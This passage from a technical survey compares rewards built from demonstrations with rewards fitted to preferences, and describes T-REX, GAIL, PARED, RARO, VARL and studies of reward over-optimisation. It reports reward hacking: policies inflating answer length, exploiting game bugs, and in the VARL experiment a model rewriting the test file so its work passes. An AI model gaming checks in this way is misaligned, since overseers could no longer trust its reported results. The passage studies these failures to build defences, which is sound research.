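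T-REX's results with simulated robots were also mixed. On HalfCheetah, the best of the early demonstrations travelled 12.5 units and the T-REX policy travelled 46.9, compared with 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy used the same crawling gait as the demonstrations but moved faster. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy trained on the better set of demonstrations travelled 7 units, while the best demonstration travelled 55.

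Brown and colleagues compared the fitted reward with the true score on play much better than any demonstration. The two rose together in five Atari games, and the policy beat its demonstrations in all five. The failures match the speed example. The fitted reward tracked the true score less closely on Ant and Hero, and in Pong it was higher for long games without a clear winner. T-REX also failed with recordings of novice human players in two maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where a player has to balance several aims and no single trend leads to a good score.

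On Q*bert, the fitted reward predicted high scores poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It collected points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The result is therefore weak evidence that T-REX had learned the aim of the game.

T-REX did worse with rankings by people than with rankings by score. When crowd workers compared the same Atari recordings, it beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It failed completely on Enduro, where only 59 per cent of the majority votes were correct.

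D-REX doesn't need these votes, but it probably can't remove a flaw that the demonstrator always shows. Random actions disrupt a habitual lurch as well as the hopping, so the lurch is most common in the runs that D-REX ranks highest. A person who ranks several demonstrations can place those with the lurch lower, provided that at least one lacks it.

GAIL trains a policy only to resemble the demonstrations, but the policy can still outperform them, because an imperfect match can be better or worse than the demonstrator. GAIL did badly on nearly all the Atari games, but on Hopper it travelled further than the best demonstration in all three T-REX trials. In the D-REX trial on Hopper, it earned a return of 2,700, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration and 2,072 for D-REX.

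### Resembling the best part of a mixed dataset

A more reliable way to outperform the average demonstrator with similarity rewards is to find the good parts of a mixed dataset and imitate only those. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do this without quality labels for training. Their method, LEOS-IL, requires only that each step be labelled with its demonstrator.

Suppose 90 per cent of Ann's recorded steps are good and 10 per cent of Ben's are, and both recorded the same number. A good step then has a 90 per cent chance of being Ann's, and a bad step a 10 per cent chance. A classifier that learns to guess the demonstrator therefore also learns to recognise good steps. LEOS-IL works as follows:

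1. It starts with random guesses of each demonstrator's skill and trains the classifier, which yields a probability f(s, a) that a step is good.
2. It updates each skill estimate to the share of that person's steps with f above 0.5, and repeats both operations.
3. An expert checks five steps, because the method can't tell by itself which of the two groups is the good one.
4. A policy trains on the reward −log(1 − f(s, a)), the same form as GAIL's, while the classifier continues to learn from the demonstrations and the policy's own behaviour.

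The researchers built six artificial demonstrators for each robot by mixing steps from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. In the harder test, only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's steps were good. The table shows average returns for that test. The last column is estimated from the average returns of the two tests' datasets, in which 10 and 50 per cent of the steps are good.

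| Robot | Dataset average | GAIL on all steps | GAIL on good steps only | LEOS-IL | Fully trained policy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 | 6,800 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 | 15,900 |
| Swimmer | 71 | 37 | 244 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 1,063 | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 | 5,600 |

LEOS-IL far exceeds the average return of the data it was given, and GAIL falls below that average when it treats every step as good. In the easier test, LEOS-IL beat the dataset average on three of the four robots, but it did not reach the estimated return of the good policy in either test. These results support the claim that a policy trained on a similarity reward can beat the average of its references, but they give no evidence that it can beat the best one.

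The test also favours the method, because all the bad steps come from one policy and the researchers gave the method the true share of good steps, which a user wouldn't know. The method relies on differences between demonstrators, so if all of them make the same mistake equally often, knowing which demonstrator took a step doesn't help detect that mistake.

### Weighting, replacing and choosing references

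Other methods give better references more weight. Pan and colleagues describe one that relies on people's ratings of how likely each demonstration is to be good, and another, WGAIL, that estimates the weights from a discriminator's output. In their tests, WGAIL beat plain GAIL in only five of eight settings, so estimated weights do not reliably help. They also describe PAIL, which fits a reward to pairwise preferences, uses it to weight the demonstrations, and adds the learner's own best attempts to the set. These additions can help the policy do better than the original demonstrations, but PAIL selects them using the preference reward, so it also carries the risk of extrapolation.

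A reference can also be good in general but wrong for the situation, as in the BLEU experiments, which went badly when the references were long answers from a top model. *RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-arm system that chooses a reference for each attempt. A small network takes the instruction and an image of the starting scene, scores recordings of the same task by how well they fit, and picks the highest-scoring one. The network learned from about 13,000 grades and 2,100 pairwise preferences, all from a GPT model, so this is another case where rankings help a method that relies on examples.

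On five tasks that were part of its training, RoboDemo succeeded in 90.0 per cent of attempts with the chosen robot recordings and 89.5 per cent with human videos. These results don't show how much choosing the recording well helped, because any recording of the same task might have worked. In the tests with human videos, a policy without a reference succeeded in 62.0 per cent of attempts, one with a reference in 71.5 per cent, and one that also kept track of its own progress in 89.5 per cent. On five new tasks, RoboDemo succeeded in only 11.5 per cent of attempts, and most of those successes came from a single task, folding a box. RoboDemo gives the policy the reference as an input rather than rewarding closeness to it, so the results are only indirect evidence about similarity rewards.

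### Continuing past the fine-tuned model

A reward built from demonstrations alone can also continue a trend. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, compare a language model before and after supervised fine-tuning. If π_P is the original model and π_S the fine-tuned one, the reward is

r(x, y) = log [π_S(y|x) / π_P(y|x)]

A response that fine-tuning made four times as probable earns log 4, or about 1.4, and one that it made less probable earns a negative reward. The fine-tuned model then writes responses to new prompts and trains on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a drift penalty measured from the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy is

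π(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) × [π_S(y|x) / π_P(y|x)]^(1/β)

The optimal policy therefore goes further than the fine-tuned model in the direction that fine-tuning moved it. Suppose fine-tuning raised the share of polite replies from 50 to 80 per cent. With β at 0.5, one of the values in the experiments, the optimal policy is polite 98 per cent of the time. But if fine-tuning also raised the share of replies with an invented fact from 5 to 10 per cent, the optimal policy invents a fact in 33 per cent of replies. The reward favours continuing both good and bad changes, as the fitted reward did with speed. Training used a very low learning rate, so the actual policies probably moved much less.

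The table shows averages over four benchmarks for Mistral-7B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 2 passes | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 6 passes | 24.2 |
| SPIN, one round | 28.3 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.4 |

Copying the references for longer made the model worse, while training with the new reward added 2.5 points. The reward can also score responses to prompts for which nobody has written an answer, which is an advantage over copying. The 2.5-point gain was uneven, since mathematics scores barely changed and the largest rise was in how often a judge preferred the model's answers to another model's. Correcting for length shrinks that rise from 8.6 to 3.5 points, which suggests that the answers had grown longer. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy at following instructions rose from 28 to 41 per cent, but accuracy on hard science questions with written reasoning fell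 from 26 to 18 per cent. All these comparisons are with the fine-tuned model, so they don't show that the policy writes better answers than its references.

Length was a bigger problem in an earlier version, which gave the reward token by token. Almost every token received some reward, and the outputs kept growing. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by giving the whole sum at the end of the response. They also warn that the reward works less well on new prompts if the demonstrations are poor.

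### When staying close is the aim

Whether it is a fault for references to limit a policy's performance depends on why the references are no better. A person who steers a robot arm by remote control may work slowly because the controls are awkward. Developers don't want the robot to copy that slowness, and they can check a faster policy by counting the objects it drops. Exceeding the reference makes sense here, as it does for a program that must pass a set of tests.

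In other tasks the demonstrator holds back for a good reason that the recordings don't show. Suppose a driver records trips along a street at 30, 40 and 50 kilometres per hour, and passengers rank the quicker trips higher. A reward fitted to speed would favour 80. The driver stayed at 50 because of the speed limit and the children on the pavement, and a policy that stays near the recordings drives at similar speeds even though it represents neither reason. Staying close to the recordings is then what keeps the policy safe, and a policy that "beats" the demonstrator by driving faster has failed. The Q*bert policy could count as either a success or a failure, depending on whether its owner wanted points or ordinary play.

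Many tasks contain both kinds of limit, and a developer can treat them separately. In the T-REX robot experiments, the researchers added a hand-written penalty on joint torques to the fitted reward, so the policy could exceed the demonstrated speed but lost reward for straining its joints. For a powered exoskeleton, a developer might fit a comfort reward to users' rankings and penalise any joint angle outside the recorded range.

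## Whether the reward survives being optimised

A hand-written penalty on torques or joint angles protects only against faults that somebody has foreseen, and training also produces faults that nobody expected. Supporters of each approach say the other's reward is easier to exploit. Supporters of similarity rewards point again to behaviour unlike anything people compared, where a score fitted to their preferences can rise without limit. Supporters of preference rewards reply that an answer can resemble a good one in length or vocabulary without being good.

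When the reward is based on a fixed distance from the reference behaviour, an exact copy gets the highest possible score, which should limit how far the policy can exploit the reward. This protection fails if the distance measure leaves out something important, such as whether a hopping robot is lying on its back. It also helps little when the policy can't closely copy the reference and has to train on partial resemblance. If the reward comes from a discriminator instead, the reference may not get the highest score.

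### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how preference rewards fail. Human judgements of many policies would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to most of those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check the policies' real quality.

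They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly exploitation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which requires sampling about 1,400 responses per prompt. By d = 5 the improvement has gone. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

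Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the damage from optimising the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

Simple noise can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for one extra point of proxy score then raises quality by half a point on average, so quality still improves, but by less than the proxy score does. A fall in quality suggests that the proxy's errors are larger, or of a different kind, in the unusual responses that optimisation produces.

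Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Correcting for response length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

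The slow growth with more comparisons that Aouad and colleagues found is part of a fuller limit, which also includes drift. The average improvement in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model. If p is 1, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 13.3, so 300 times as much data justifies less than twice as much divergence.

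Their simulated labeller had 70 billion parameters, and much smaller proxies picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape is uncertain. They also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning by reweighting finished responses, without training a policy. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and his co-authors used new human labels or fitted such a curve for a similarity reward.

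### Word overlap against a reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. It used Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. One reward was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with that summary, and the other was a reward model fitted to people's choices between summaries. A language model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, software picked the one with the highest score, and people compared it with the original summary. As the number of summaries increased, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models tested.

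ROUGE also predicted labellers' preferences less accurately as the summaries improved. It matched their choices on about 57 per cent of pairs from fine-tuned models, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model still matched their choices on 62 per cent of the pairs from the model trained on human feedback.

When the researchers trained policies on an early version of the reward model with weaker and weaker drift penalties, the summaries first got better and then got worse. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Even the final reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of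 the time.

This is good evidence against rewarding word overlap with a single ordinary reference, but weaker evidence against rewarding closeness to references in general. Labellers gave top marks to only 23 per cent of the reference summaries, compared with 45 per cent of the best policy's summaries. The final reward models were also trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Later results from BLEUBERI and POLAR suggest that better references and better measures of closeness would narrow the gap.

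### PARED: a discriminator with eight inputs

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, provide a more recent test. Their method, PARED, uses a discriminator simple enough for a person to inspect. It describes each response with eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns on a scale of 1 to 10;
- the proportions of five topics, which a standard statistical method estimates from the words in the response;
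- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

Let z be the list of these numbers, with the first two divided by 10. The software adds their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 terms in all, written P₂(z). A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

D(z) = σ(w · P₂(z) + b)

reward = log D(z)

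The reward is always negative and approaches 0 as D approaches 1.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations in its main experiments came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 2,000 answers for adults and 2,000 for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy, based on a 3-billion-parameter model, learned to answer both. Normally PARED refits the discriminator throughout training, with half the weight on the original data and half on the policy's recent responses and their matching demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers trained policies with the discriminator frozen after its first fit.

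The table shows the results when training started from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The win rates are against the original model, before any fine-tuning, and leave out ties.

| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Average length at the end (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
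| Win rate | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The AUC is the chance that a random demonstration gets a higher score than a random response from the policy, so it is 0.5 if the discriminator can't tell them apart. Here it was 0.076, so the frozen discriminator scored the policy's response above the demonstration about 92 per cent of the time. The policy's answers had also grown to nearly three times the demonstrations' average of 532 tokens. The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 79.0 per cent before this training, so optimising the frozen reward made it considerably worse.

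The discriminator's weights explain how this happened. For adult users, the weight on length was 2.57 and the weight on its square was 2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the length feature from 0.28 to 0.72, and these two terms alone multiply the odds of "demonstration" by about ten. Because both weights are positive, their contribution keeps rising far beyond the length of a typical demonstration. A reward based on distance from a reference length, such as 532 tokens, would have penalised the longer answers. The frozen discriminator instead kept rewarding greater length, following a trend like the reward fitted to speed in the earlier robot example.

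The trend may not even have reflected a real difference between the demonstrations and the policy. After fine-tuning, the two were so similar on the eight features that the AUC in the refitted run was only 0.52 at the start. A discriminator fitted to such similar groups can easily pick up small or accidental differences. When training started from the original model, which was much easier to distinguish from the demonstrations, the frozen reward did not cause a similar growth in length.

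Refitting helped because long answers soon entered the discriminator's data as examples of the policy's output, which made length a poor sign of expertise. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, even with a frozen discriminator. In runs that started from the original model, removing length apparently worked better. The win rate was 83.2 per cent with a frozen reward that excluded length and 72.1 per cent with a refitted reward that included it. A developer who inspects the weights can sometimes fix a reward without refitting it, if the fault lies in a feature with a recognisable name.

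### PARED and direct preference optimisation

Wiliński and colleagues also compared PARED with DPO and with a simpler reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The figures are again win rates against the original model.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
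| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

After fine-tuning, PARED is nearly four points ahead of DPO, although their margins of error overlap. But software made DPO's pairs by marking each GPT-5.1 answer as the winner and a saved answer from the policy as the loser, without anyone comparing the two. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same demonstrations and provides no evidence about rewards fitted to human choices. PARED also had extra help from the language model that scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and it trained on fresh responses for 1,250 steps, while DPO trained on the saved pairs for 250.

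One language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all the results, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which reduces bias from the order but not any bias towards a particular style. The ranking also changed with a different policy. For a fine-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, PARED won 61.8 per cent of comparisons and DPO 54.2 per cent, but the plain average of the two scores won 75.9 per cent.

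PARED improved the fine-tuned model without bringing it closer to the demonstrations overall. On the features that defined the reward, a measure of the gap between the model's answers and the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during training, but the judge still preferred the new answers.

### Rewards that follow the policy

An earlier method, Inverse-RLignment, kept its discriminator fixed. According to Wiliński and his co-authors, Sun and van der Schaar trained it in 2024 to distinguish a model's outputs before fine-tuning from its outputs afterwards. Because both sets of text come from the same model, the discriminator is less likely to learn only to identify who wrote them. With a perfect discriminator, the log-odds would equal the reward in Self-Rewarding PPO, so they could extend bad trends in the same way. Sun and van der Schaar used their reward only to pick the best of several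 finished responses, which limits how far a policy can exploit it.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) update the reward continuously in RARO, the method introduced in *Escaping the Verifier*. A single language model acts as both the policy and a critic. The critic is given an expert answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and a smaller reward for a tie. If the tie reward is 0.55, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55 per cent. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and a smaller reward, set separately, for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and the policy would then train on random rewards.

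On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.5 per cent accuracy with RARO and 42.3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. It reached 36.9 per cent with several rounds of DPO, in which the expert's answers were the preferred ones, and 66.2 per cent with reinforcement learning that used a program to check the answers. RARO never used that program in training, so its gain can't come merely from exploiting the critic's errors.

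RARO depends on training the critic on a store of past answers. When this was removed in tests with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. Presumably the policy could then return to earlier ways of fooling the critic that the critic no longer detected. Accuracy also fell, to 36.9 per cent, when the critic judged one answer at a time. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, so these differences are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

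Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do without a discriminator. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), takes many features of each response from inside a frozen language model and moves the policy's average features towards those of the demonstrations. A simplified version of the reward is

r(y) = (m_E − m_π) · φ(y)

where φ(y) is the list of features of response y, m_E is their average over the demonstrations, and m_π is their average over the policy's current responses. If length were the only feature, longer answers would earn more as long as the policy's average was below the demonstrations' average. Once the policy overshot, the sign would change and shorter answers would earn more. The reward corrects itself without any refitting, but only for averages. A policy that wrote half its answers far too short and half far too long could still match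 the average length.

EBFT matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with a verifier on coding and translation, and outperformed supervised fine-tuning. Its features come from inside a network and have no names, so a developer can't check them for a length shortcut as easily as PARED's features.

### Demonstrations as protection for a verifier

Demonstrations can also make a different kind of reward harder to exploit. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a discriminator with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

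reward = V × D

where V is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration.

The test task was an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberate weakness. The model had to return two files, one with its solution and one with the unchanged test. The reward came from running the returned test, so the model could pass by rewriting it. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the demonstrations and cheated in this way in 10 per cent of them.

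With the verifier alone, the policy cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases. With VARL, it cheated in 1 per cent, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had begun to recognise cheating as typical of the policy. In theory, an ideal discriminator stops discouraging cheating once it is as common in the policy's outputs as in the demonstrations. The policy's final rate was well below the demonstrations' 10 per cent, so matching the demonstrations doesn't fully explain the result.

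Multiplying the two rewards worked much better on the puzzle than adding them. A cheating answer with D = 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05 if the two are multiplied, but 1.05 if they are added, which is more than any honest wrong answer can get. On a bug-fixing task, where the two rewards rarely conflicted, the choice made little difference.

In a story-writing task, the discriminator relied heavily on length when it received whole stories, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced but did not eliminate the instability of training against a changing discriminator.

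### Defences that both approaches can use

The drift penalty is one defence, but it discourages useful changes as well as exploitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stiennon and colleagues make the usual argument that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. But the PARED run in which answers nearly tripled in length also had a drift penalty.

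The penalty also failed to prevent cheating on the arithmetic puzzle, but it was very weak. If the fine-tuned model copies the demonstrations and cheats 10 per cent of the time, a policy that always cheats but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from that model. The largest β tested was 0.01, so the penalty for always cheating would be at most 0.023, while the reward for passing the test was 1. A penalty tens of times stronger might have stopped the cheating, but would also have made it harder for the policy to learn to solve the puzzles.

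Another defence is to use an ensemble of reward models, like the three that Christiano and his co-authors averaged. If three models give a strange answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, the policy earns much less from the average of 4 than it would from the 9 alone, and a cautious developer could use the lowest score instead. Aouad and his co-authors cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members share, such as scoring long answers too highly. A developer could combine discriminators or distance measures in the same way, though the PARED, RARO and VARL experiments don't test this.

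New data can correct shared mistakes, and the two approaches differ most in how they obtain it. Refitting a preference model requires people to judge the policy's new behaviour, whereas refitting a discriminator needs no new human work because the source of each answer is already recorded. Stiennon and his co-authors increased their labels from about 11,000 for the first reward model to about 65,000 for the last. More than 8,000 of the new labels compared pairs of summaries from policies trained on an earlier reward model, where that model's mistakes were most likely to show.

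The human labels cost more than refitting a discriminator, but they can show whether a change in the policy's answers is an improvement. A discriminator can detect only that the answers have changed. If the policy learns to explain fractions more clearly than any of the demonstrations, a refitted discriminator may lower the reward for the new explanation as it becomes common. A person comparing that explanation with a demonstration can choose the clearer one.

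## Whether the reward captures the intended feature of behaviour

A person who picks the clearer of two explanations doesn't say what made it clearer, and the explanation they picked may also have been shorter. Demonstrations have a similar gap, because a recording shows what the demonstrator did but not which parts mattered. Several different rewards can therefore fit the same data, even if every label is right and every demonstration is good. Supporters of preference rewards argue that comparisons rule out more of these rewards, since each comparison includes something the person rejected. Supporters of similarity rewards reply that a policy that reproduces all of a good recording also reproduces the part that mattered.

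### Fast and upright

Suppose someone wants Hopper to stay upright and doesn't care about speed. In every comparison, one clip shows the robot upright at 3 metres per second and the other shows it leaning at 1 metre per second. The person picks the upright clip 88 per cent of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 2. If the reward is w_v × speed + w_u × posture, where posture is 1 for upright and 0 for leaning, the labels require only that

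2w_v + w_u = 2

A reward for speed alone (w_v = 1, w_u = 0) and a reward for posture alone (w_v = 0, w_u = 2) both fit perfectly. Developers often penalise large weights, and the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights is w_v = 0.8 and w_u = 0.4. The closeness reward is minus the straight-line distance from the preferred clip. The last two columns repeat the calculation with speed rescaled so that 1 metre per second becomes 0 and 3 metres per second becomes 1.

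| Behaviour | Fitted reward | Closeness | Fitted, rescaled | Closeness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright at 3 m/s | 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright at 1 m/s | 1.2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Leaning at 3 m/s | 2.4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Leaning at 6 m/s | 4.8 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −1.8 |

The reward based on similarity to reference behaviour works well as long as the robot can be both fast and upright, because it is highest for that behaviour. The reward learned from pairwise preferences is highest for leaning at 6 metres per second, so the resulting policy loses the upright posture, which was the one thing the person wanted.

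Now suppose the floor is icy, and the robot can either hop slowly upright or lean and reach 3 metres per second. Both rewards score leaning higher when speed is in metres per second, but score the two options equally after rescaling. The outcome therefore depends on the units, which nobody chose with the person's wishes in mind. A few comparisons between slow upright clips and fast leaning ones would correct the reward fitted to preferences. The similarity reward uses a fixed distance that these comparisons would not change, so somebody would have to give speed less weight or add a slow, upright demonstration.

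### What unlimited data would still hide

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between rewards stay hidden even with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a group of rewards but cannot single one out. Some of the hidden differences are harmless and others are not:

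- **Shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, so shaping never changes the best policy.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. Suppose a step onto a wet floor makes the robot slip half the time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as +10 for slipping and −10 for staying up. On a floor where the robot slips 90 per cent of the time, the second reward averages +8, so it encourages the step.
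- **Impossible moves** can have any reward at all, because they never happen in the training environment. They may become possible in a new one.

The table shows which differences would not be visible in each kind of data. "Noisy" demonstrators choose better actions more often, with probabilities given by a known formula, while "perfect" ones take only the best actions. The comparisons cover clips of every length and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

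| Difference between two rewards | Comparisons | Noisy demonstrations | Perfect demonstrations | Can change the best policy in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | visible | hidden | hidden | no |
| Doubling every reward | visible | visible | hidden | no |
| Redistribution | visible | hidden | hidden | yes |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | visible | visible | hidden | yes |
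| Rewards for impossible moves | hidden | hidden | hidden | yes |

In theory, demonstrations leave a more harmful ambiguity than preferences do. Skalse and his co-authors prove that redistribution can give an action any average reward in a new environment if the action's outcomes have different probabilities there. Demonstrations therefore can't guarantee that a reward will transfer, even from a simulator to a slightly different real robot. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the outcome.

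The advantage of comparisons depends on strong assumptions, including that people compare even a single step with an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, as they usually do, comparisons also cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. This constant matters in Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls. A large positive constant rewards staying up, and a large negative one makes it best to fall at once.

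Comparisons can also reveal too little if people always pick the better outcome, because their choices then show only the order of the rewards. Suppose a safe action earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 keeps the order the same, but the risky action then averages 0.75 and the safe one looks better. Occasional "wrong" choices solve this problem because their frequency shows how far apart the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues find that either comparisons with this kind of noise or demonstrations are enough to find a best policy if the environment stays the same.

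This analysis doesn't apply to a pure closeness reward, because such a reward doesn't estimate the person's reward. Another thousand recordings of fast, upright hopping would not change the relative penalties for slowing down and leaning over. All the information about which features of behaviour matter must therefore come from the choice of distance.

### High accuracy on the wrong feature

Real comparisons cover only a small part of what a robot could do. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested the consequences on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Software labelled about 52,000 pairs for each task without errors, and the reward model received all the relevant information as input. The table shows how well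 the reward model predicted new labels, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the learned reward and on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training algorithm. The reward model relied on features that accompanied good behaviour in the data without making it good, a problem called causal confusion. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the data. The reward model learned to reward reductions in the signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's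 head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the policy folded the arm and spun it.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. When the simulated labels contained errors, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high but the policies did much worse. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too.

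These reward models were trained once, on a fixed set of pairs. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting labels online, while the policy trains, because people would soon see a spoon behind somebody's head and reject it. Discriminators trained without comparisons can make the same kind of mistake, as PARED's frozen discriminator did with length.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the right goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Neither a better reward model nor a better measure of distance from the reference behaviour would prevent this, because both goals lead to the same behaviour during training.

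### Asking for the reason

A person who chooses a clip usually knows why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use short written reasons in a method called ReCouPLe. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and the reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

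φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The Bradley–Terry loss applies only to the first part's reward, φ_reason · θ. A second loss penalises the squared difference between the two clips' remaining rewards, φ_rest · θ, and a third prevents the reason from making up the whole reward.

In the Hopper example, let the two coordinates of φ be speed and posture, with ψ = (0, 1) for the reason "it stays upright" and θ = (1, 1). The clips are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so their rewards differ by 3. The reason accounts for 1 of this difference and speed for the other 2, so the penalty is 2² = 4. To reduce the penalty, the encoder has to shrink the difference due to speed, which leaves posture to explain the choice.

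The main test used two cubes of different sizes, and the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model still ranked the right trajectory higher, averaged over tasks and three seeds. The two-task columns cover picking and placing for numerical inputs, and picking and pushing for image inputs.

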